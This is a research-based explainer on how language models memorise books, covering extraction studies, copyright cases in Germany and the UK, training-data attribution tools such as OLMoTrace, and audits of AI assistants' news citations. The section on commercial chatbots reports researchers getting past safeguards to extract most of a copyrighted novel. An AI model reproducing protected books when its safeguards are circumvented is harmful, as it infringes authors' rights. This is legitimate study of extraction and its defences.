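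| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models trained on Books3, which included the same copy of *Harry Potter* for each. The evidence suggests that Llama had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

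Larger models generally memorised more, and newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size. Memorisation also varied by developer. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers couldn't confirm that the Qwen and DeepSeek models had been trained on the whole book.

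A model may have memorised a book even when coverage is low. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

High coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could use the test to obtain it, because every opening comes from the book itself. Anyone who could supply all the openings would already have at least half the text. The *Harry Potter* experiment separately tested whether Llama could produce a continuous copy. The researchers gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it then continued from its own output, apart from chapter headings that their program added. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the 304-page original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. Few of the other books were memorised well enough for this method to be likely to work.

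### When a match is evidence of memorisation

Suppose a model receives the opening of a sentence from an invented town's minutes, "The council closed Alder Bridge on 3 March after the engineer", and correctly continues with "reported cracks in the". It could easily have guessed those four words without having seen the minutes. A match of several dozen words is much harder to explain as a guess.

Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, to count text as extracted. The prompt also must not contain the text being extracted. If a user types the first line of *Harry Potter* and a chatbot repeats it, that shows only that the chatbot can follow instructions. Cooper wrote the note partly because people planning lawsuits had asked about a study that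 counted matches of only five words.

The best check is to run the same test on text the model can't have memorised. In the 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues did this with Llama, using novels published after it was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the novel they describe in detail reached a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵, so their threshold of 0.1% was very cautious.

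*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a method for setting the threshold. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with 5,000 from entries written after its training data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

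The test for books paired each one with a recent book by the same author. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, with the newer novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe removed. Text in the older book counted as memorised if it was more predictable to the model than any remaining passage in the newer one. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

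These thresholds are between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so many of the memorised passages would never appear in practice. At a thousand tries per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would probably take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. Cooper and colleagues estimated that someone limited to 100,000 tries per passage could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% with small differences allowed.

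The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3%, because it depends on how well one newer book represents the probabilities a model would give the author's prose if it had not memorised it. But the figure was still 55.6% when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, so most of it doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards to stop it from reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, and in some runs they had to get past those safeguards. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the same order as in the book.

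Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also produced nearly all of a second copyrighted book and of two public-domain books. But most runs on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

The longest near-exact passages, in words, also varied widely:

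| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |
| *Frankenstein* (public domain) | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |

The table shows that commercial models had memorised very long passages. It isn't a fair ranking of the four companies, because the settings differed between models and Ahmed and colleagues mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

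Generating the *Harry Potter* text cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini. Few people would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy for much less. Gemini's low cost weakens that argument, but its copy is missing a quarter of the book.

### What filters can do

A developer can leave protected books out of the training data. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract text from only four small areas. These contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources.

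So leaving out a book seems to prevent memorisation of its distinctive text, but not of lines that many websites quote. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorised the same well-known passages of *Beloved*. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces such memorisation without excluding whole books. Excluding books can make a model worse at predicting text, as happened in the SILO experiment, which used permissively licensed training data.

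An output filter, which is added after training, compares what the model writes with a store of protected text and blocks the answer if the match is too long. The filter is a small search engine, and it needs either copies of the protected works or codes computed from them. A filter that blocks only exact matches of 50 tokens would miss a copy with one word changed in every 30. Filters also can't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

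The tests on commercial chatbots suggest that safeguards help but aren't reliable. GPT-4.1's refusal kept most of *Harry Potter* from appearing, but Claude produced almost the whole book despite its safeguards. The tests covered complete products, so they can't separate the effect of output filters from that of training the model to refuse.

Another approach is to change the trained model's internal workings. Existing methods often make the model's other predictions worse because they intervene everywhere. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, intervene only where internal signals suggest that the model is recalling text word for word. Across four benchmarks, their method suppressed memorised text about as well as strong existing methods, and needed 10 to 100 times less computation than those that rely on optimisation.

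### Whether the parameters contain a copy

Even if a filter blocks every copied passage, the parameters may still contain the memorised text. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can itself be a copy of works it was trained on.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had output in response to simple prompts. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the Munich Regional Court found that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs also infringed copyright. The court reasoned that if ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics, they had to be fixed in its parameters, even if they were stored as probabilities. Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't apply because it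 allows copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of works in a model.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Training took place outside the UK, so an important remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court held that it was not. Getty's pictures had influenced the parameters during training, but the judge found that the model did not store the pictures and never had.

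The cases differed in their evidence as well as their law. GEMA could point to particular lyrics that ChatGPT had produced, whereas the English judge found that the model before her stored none of the works. A court could accept both findings of fact and conclude that some models contain copies of some works. But the Munich court has since taken a position that is harder to reconcile with the English one.

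In July 2026 a German court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music, in a case about six songs that included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or recording in compressed form and loses some detail, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a publication for freelance journalists. It held that the model contained copies of the songs because someone could get them back out. The Freelance says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

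These decisions could still change. The ruling against OpenAI was still under appeal at the end of July 2026 and the Suno ruling was not yet final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's highest court may also influence the German cases, and its Advocate General has given a view on trained models in *Like Company v Google*.

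The measured probabilities can be used to test the comparison with compressed files. If a model gives a passage probability p after a given opening, identifying that exact passage takes log₂(1/p) bits beyond the opening. Fifty tokens of plain text take up about 1,600 bits. A passage with a probability of 0.1% needs only 10 bits beyond the opening, and one with a probability of 50% needs one. In the matched books that Llama had never seen, even the most predictable passages needed about 70 to 90 bits.

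By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all the information needed to reproduce much of *Harry Potter*, so the comparison with an MP3 seems fair. It doesn't seem fair for *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. The model therefore contains more than general statistics about language, but it isn't a copy of everything it trained on.

An MP3 player also plays the same song every time, whereas a model may produce a memorised passage once in three tries or once in a billion. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared. No American court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work counts as a copy of it, but some have rejected the broader claim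 that a model is an infringing adaptation merely because it was trained on protected works.

A functional test would probably treat Llama as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, since a short opening was enough to produce the book. It might not count most of the memorised parts of *The Da Vinci Code* as copies, because they would take more than 100,000 tries per passage to extract. Courts would still have to decide how many tries are too many, and whether a filter makes extraction difficult enough to change the answer. Lemley and Cooper consider the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

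Whether a model contains a copy of a book matters most for open-weight models, because every download would make another copy. American courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, and could order a company to destroy the model. Developers could argue that the copy is fair use if the model's output doesn't infringe. That argument is stronger for a company that keeps its model private than for one that distributes it. But ROSS failed to win on the basis of its harmless output, which weakens the argument for both.

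A joint lawsuit by all authors would also be difficult, because whether a model contains a copy depends on the book and can differ even between books by the same author. Kadrey would have much weaker evidence against Llama 3.1 70B than Coates would.

### A copied passage without its source

A search engine that displays a page from a novel normally displays the title too. A chatbot can output the same page as part of an answer, without quotation marks or the author's name. Someone who uses the passage in an article or a school essay may not know it is a copy. Readers will often recognise a passage from *Harry Potter*, but many would not recognise one from *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

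The copy may also be inaccurate. In a passage that Grok 3 reproduced from *The Catcher in the Rye*, an old man gets "a big kick" out of buying a blanket, where J. D. Salinger wrote "a big bang". A reader without the book couldn't tell that the wording had changed, even if they knew the source. An excerpt from a search index avoids this problem.

A user who suspects that a model has copied a passage can put a distinctive phrase from it into an ordinary search engine and may find the original. Tools such as OLMoTrace can search the training data itself, but only for models whose developers have made that data available.

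Google's book search also limited how much text it displayed, and such limits are hard to build into a model. They kept researchers working for the authors who sued Google below 16% of any book. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than three quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro, including 9,070 words in one near-continuous passage.

The American court that approved Google's project also relied on the fact that Google kept its scans secure, and nobody had stolen them. Cooper and colleagues point out that extracting text from a model is a little like hacking into a collection like Google's, but they think people who want a pirated book will find easier ways to get one.

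Google could stop showing snippets of a book when the rights holder filled in a form. A chatbot's operator can add a book to its output filter, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one website 105,029 times in May 2025.

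## Tracing generated text to training documents with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace searches a language model's training data for word sequences that also appear in the model's answer, and shows the user the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released it in April 2025 for its OLMo models.

### Why generated text has no record of its sources

A search index stores each passage with an identifier for its document, but training a language model does not record which documents affected which parameters. Each adjustment to the parameters combines the effects of a batch of documents, and the next batch changes the same parameters again. The training data of OLMo 2 32B contains about 144 tokens for each of the model's 32 billion parameters.

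A developer could log every document the model trained on, but the log would not show which documents influenced a particular generated sentence.

### How OLMoTrace finds matches

OLMoTrace runs after the model has finished writing, so unlike the retrieval step in a RAG system, it can't affect the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest sequences in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A sequence can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
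2. Keep the rarer sequences. The system multiplies together the frequencies of a sequence's tokens in the training data and keeps the sequences with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each sequence, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping sequences, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query.

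Suppose a model trained on the invented town's archive writes: "Alder Bridge shut in 1962 after the engineer reported cracks in the north pier. It was a turning point for the town." The table shows four matches, with invented word frequencies such as 5% for "the" and 0.0002% for "pier".

| Matching words | Product of frequencies | Kept? | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after the engineer reported cracks in the north pier" | 10⁻³¹ | Yes | Council minutes |
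| "It was a turning point for the town" | 5 × 10⁻²² | Yes | 40 web pages |
| "shut in 1962" | 10⁻¹¹ | No | A page about a cinema |
| "Alder Bridge" | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | No | Council minutes |

The answer has 22 words. If each word is one token, the system keeps two sequences. It fetches the minutes and ten of the 40 web pages, then ranks the minutes first because they also contain "Alder" and "Bridge". A football club's history that includes the phrase about a turning point ranks near the bottom. A newspaper report that describes the closure in different words wouldn't appear, even if the model had learned the year from it.

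OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, Ai2 built an index in advance that lists every position in the training text, ordered by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match starting at a given word in an answer, the system finds where the answer's text from that word onward would fall in the index. One of the two entries on either side of that place must contain the longest match, so a single lookup is enough. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds on average.

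A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. Ai2 then adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, because its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's. In the final version, GPT-4o rated 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five as 2 or 3. These figures may be slightly too high, since Ai2 chose the settings based on GPT-4o's scores and didn't report human ratings of the result. They also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, which is a much easier test than whether the model learned from it.

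### What a match proves

A match proves that the words occur in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace displayed hobbit fan fiction with the same line. The line comes from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, which the fan fiction was probably quoting too, so the model could have learned it from many other pages.

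*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can reproduce a passage without exact copies of it in the training data. The researchers collected 50-token training passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. It could complete some because the data still contained near-copies or shorter fragments, and others because they were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

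For that 40%, a search of the original training data would have found an exact copy of the text, but the model would still have produced the text if that copy had been deleted.

Searching for exact words can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many files share. With more than 15 tokens of code, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on how highly it ranked the true source, although it did better with seven tokens.

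Methods that don't depend on exact words also have trouble with rewording. *DataDignity* (2026) introduced a trained scoring method that put the source document in its top ten for 77% of plain queries but only 44% of queries with disguised wording, averaged over nine models.

A trace may also cover the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision. The decision presumably has far fewer words, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, a user would learn very little from the matches about where the decision came from.

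### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a particular document had been absent from the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that document, but testing every document in OLMo 2's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. An influence function makes the estimate from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for a document z and an output z′:

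influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. When a document and an output have similar gradients, training on the document also tends to make the output more probable. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, and its inverse converts a gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would shift.

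A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. Its ten training documents are numbers, and the loss for each is half the squared difference from θ, so training sets θ to their average, which is 3. One document is 6, and the output to explain is 5. The document's gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, the output's is 3 − 5 = −2, and H is 1. Multiplying these gives 6, and dividing by the number of documents gives a predicted rise of 0.6 in the output's loss if the document is removed. Retraining on the other nine moves θ to 2.67, and the loss actually rises by 0.72.

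Language models fit the theory less well, since the formula assumes that training has reached a point of minimum loss, and developers usually stop earlier. Duplicates also cause problems. If the minutes and a newspaper both report why the bridge closed, removing either one changes the model little, so both may get low scores even though the model learned the fact from them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant documents lower the accuracy of attribution methods.

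The calculation also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximation called TrackStar and applied it to a model of that size. TrackStar compressed the gradient of every training passage to 65,536 numbers, and the index took up 87 terabytes. OLMoTrace's index fits on 40 terabytes of disks and covers about 29 times as much text.

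Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to compare textual and causal attribution on 5,415 facts. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points and BM25's by 0.83.

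The passages that state a fact often aren't the ones that affect the model most. When the model correctly named Germany as the home of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. In the terms of Worledge and colleagues, BM25 is better at finding corroborative sources and TrackStar at finding contributive ones. The evidence for TrackStar is somewhat circular, however, because gradients by definition closely predict the effect of one more training step. The evidence also doesn't show what the model would have done if it had never seen the passage.

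Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained pairs of small models, one on a whole collection and the other on the same collection without the sentences about certain facts, and studied only the facts that the first model got right and the second didn't. They then checked how many of the ten sentences each method scored highest named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. The best method reached 35% on one collection and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences named only one part, and some, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," were uninformative.

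These percentages probably understate the accuracy of influence functions. The researchers didn't count sentences naming only Paris as correct, but such sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, and the researchers had also removed many of them from the second model's training data. The models were also small, and Chang and colleagues found that influence and factual content agree more closely as models grow. But results on larger models are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

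The choice of method can also determine who gets credit. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They used each method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between methods based on shared words and methods based on gradients, these predictions were right less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers warn that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. Both an author and a developer could do this in a dispute over payment, and Sindlinger and colleagues caution that errors could lead to unfair compensation or blame. Influence functions seem useful for studying models, but the evidence doesn't support using them to divide payments.

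### Who can run a trace

OLMoTrace needs a model's complete training data, and so does any influence function meant to rank all of it. Ai2 publishes its models' training data along with their code and parameters, as GeekWire reported when OLMoTrace came out. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection, and Hugging Face has released the data for its small SmolLM2 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full training data. Meta lets people download its Llama models but not the text they were trained on.

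A company with private training data could still run OLMoTrace itself and show users the matches. But the tool displays excerpts from training documents, which would make it easier for copyright owners to discover that the company used their work. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the company had searched all of its data.

### Keeping text outside the parameters

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping text in a separate store that the model consults as it writes. An early version, kNN-LM, comes from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. For every token in a collection, the store holds an embedding of the text before it, together with the token itself. When the model is about to write a token, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current one. The tokens that followed them get probabilities that depend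 on how close each context is, and the system mixes these with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y | x)

Suppose the text so far ends with "the engineer reported cracks in the north". The model alone gives "pier" a probability of 10%, while similar contexts in the store, mostly from the minutes, give it 80%. With λ at 0.25, the final probability is 27.5%. If the store records which document each entry came from, an operator can measure the effect of the minutes by deleting their entries and running the model again without retraining it.

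The store also improved predictions. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.6, which fell to 13.7 with a store of 3 billion tokens. Training the same kind of model on all 3 billion tokens gave a perplexity of 15.2. But it is hard to determine how much each entry contributed when every token draws on 1,024 of them. An answer of 100 tokens would involve more than 100,000 entries, and the parameters' contribution still can't be traced.

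SILO used the kNN-LM method to keep copyrighted text in a datastore instead of the model's parameters. Min and colleagues tested removal with the seven Harry Potter novels, predicting each book with the other six in the datastore. Perplexity averaged 12.9. It rose to 16.5 after they deleted the six books, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore. In one example, the model predicted the word "Azkaban" in the sixth novel by finding a passage in the fourth, so the operator could credit that passage. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could receive a payment each time their text contributes to a prediction.

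SILO loses more quality on books than its average scores suggest. Even with the store, its perplexity on a general collection of books was 17.4, compared with 12.6 for a similar model trained on ordinary data. Searching the store for every token also made it considerably slower. SILO can still copy protected text from the store, so an operator may need permission to keep the text there.

Later designs use an external database only for facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trained models to look up facts in a database instead of learning them. Deleting entries removed the facts without harming the model's other abilities, but preparing the training data required additional resources.

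The current version is Co-LMLM (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Before training, other language models mark short factual phrases in the text, such as a date or a birthplace. Training then skips the marked phrases, so the model learns when it needs a fact but gets no direct practice in producing it. When the trained model needs a fact, it outputs a special marker. The system uses the model's internal state at that marker as an embedding, finds the closest entry in the store and copies its phrase into the answer. Each entry belongs to one source document, so the operator can tell which document the phrase came from.

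With a store built from Wikipedia, a Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters correctly answered 21.2% of a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary model of the same size and training data. A large gap was likely because the ordinary model had nothing to look up. More surprisingly, Co-LMLM did about as well as the ordinary model on general language tests, which suggests that moving facts out of the parameters needn't make a model worse at other things. But these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial chatbot. On one set of questions about obscure subjects, most errors came from retrieving the wrong entry.

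Removal isn't complete either. With the store switched off, the model still correctly finished 27.4% of a set of factual statements, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary model. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, such as naming a common country. Others could come from facts that the marking process missed, which deleting an entry from the store wouldn't remove.

Co-LMLM credits sources only for the phrases it copies. If the minutes and a newspaper both give the date of the bridge's closure, the system credits whichever entry it retrieves, even if the other document reported the date first. An essayist whose prose helped the model learn to write gets no credit, because everything outside the marked phrases still goes into the parameters.

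## The EBU and BBC audit of citations in AI assistants' answers

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer, then cite the pages they found. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check 2,709 answers to questions about the news. They found significant problems with the sources in 31% of the answers.

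### How an answer gets its citations

An assistant of this kind is a RAG system whose collection is the web. It numbers the pages it retrieves before giving them to the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe several ways to add the citations:

- The model writes the answer without any documents, and the system then searches for pages that support it.
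- The model writes the answer from retrieved pages, and a second search finds pages to cite, which may be different ones.
- The model writes the citations itself as it answers.

Citations that the system adds after generating an answer can't show where the answer came from. Even when the model writes the citations itself, it generates a marker such as "[2]" like any other token, so page 2 may not have affected the sentence before it.

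The audit has examples of failures that seem to come from different steps:

- The search finds the wrong page. Copilot answered that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.
- The model misreads the right page. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited explains that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.
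- The claim comes from the model's memory. In late May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, five weeks after his death. One of its two citations was the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster.
- The citations have little to do with the answer. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. It referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

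These diagnoses are partly guesses, because outsiders can't see which pages a product read. For example, ChatGPT might have taken the wrong pope's name from an old web page.

A model that writes a web address token by token can produce one that doesn't exist, just as a model can invent document identifiers when it has no list of valid ones. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found links to pages on its site that had never existed. It worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on divisive topics. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also reports invented links, as well as citations of copied articles instead of the originals.

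### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the percentage of statements in an answer that their citations support. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that support the statement they follow. An assistant that had searched the invented town's archive might write five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Cited documents | Citations that give support | Is the statement supported? |
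|---|---|---|---|
| Early in 1962 the town had its worst flood in sixty years and closed Alder Bridge. | Short history, minutes | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The engineer had reported cracks in the north pier. | Minutes | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| In summer, ferries crossed every half hour. | Timetable | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| The flood had caused the cracks. | Short history | 0 of 1 | No |
| The bridge reopened in 1964. | Minutes | 0 of 1 | No |

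Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations give support, so precision is 67%.

Precision and recall can each mislead on their own. Deleting the last two citations would raise precision to 100% without making the answer more reliable. Citing all three documents after every statement would cut precision to 4 of 15, or 27%, without changing recall. Neither number measures whether the statements are true. The bridge may really have reopened in 1964, and the minutes may be wrong about the cracks.

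Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four early AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. The broadcasters' results can't be compared directly with these figures because the audit's journalists rated whole answers. An answer with nine well-cited statements and one badly misattributed one could count as having a significant problem, so the 31% isn't the share of citations that were wrong.

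### What the journalists found

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". A total of 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, such as accuracy or sourcing, they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues.

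| Answers with significant issues | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| With sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| With direct quotes, if the answer had any | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |

The assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy. Depending on the assistant, 18% to 22% of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini produced more than half of the answers with significant sourcing problems, while the other three assistants together had such problems in 18% of their answers.

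Part of Gemini's problem was missing citations, which the audit counted along with wrong ones. In 42% of its answers, Gemini linked to no specific page. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were false or that nobody could check, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged this habit. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Few people ask for news that way, so 72% may overstate how badly Gemini cited sources in ordinary use. However, many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites and lifted the blocks while they collected the answers, which made the test easier than ordinary use in that respect.

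The journalists also had a reason to be strict, because they were judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work. Teams at each broadcaster checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue, but these teams had the same employers as the journalists.

A wrong citation can harm the organisation it names. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the site of GPB, the Georgian broadcaster, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Yle's reviewers described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

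The BBC had run a smaller test with answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the proportion of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The questions and some of the product versions had changed, so these figures show an improvement but are only a rough measure of its size.

### Newer audits

The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Audits from 2026 test newer models, but each covers only part of what the EBU and BBC audit covered.

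Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots in February 2026. Researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services and collected 12,600 answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or used a similar page with different facts. When a chatbot retrieved a correct source, it almost always answered correctly.

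In one case, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy on the Hindi questions averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services.

So misreading seems to be a smaller problem than in the broadcasters' examples, though multiple choice makes the task easier. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

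The Stanford researchers also recorded which sites the chatbots cited. Every question came from a BBC article, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages, and the researchers think this explains much of the difference. A chatbot that follows this instruction will cite another site's account of a story, even if the BBC reported it first.

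Chatbots often link to a publisher without naming it. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from four companies about 140 Canadian news articles with web search on. They found that 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. ChatGPT did so in 54% of its answers and Gemini in 2%. When the question asked for sources, the naming rates rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude.

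With web search off, the models showed some knowledge of 74% of the stories from before their training ended, but 92% of those answers gave no source.

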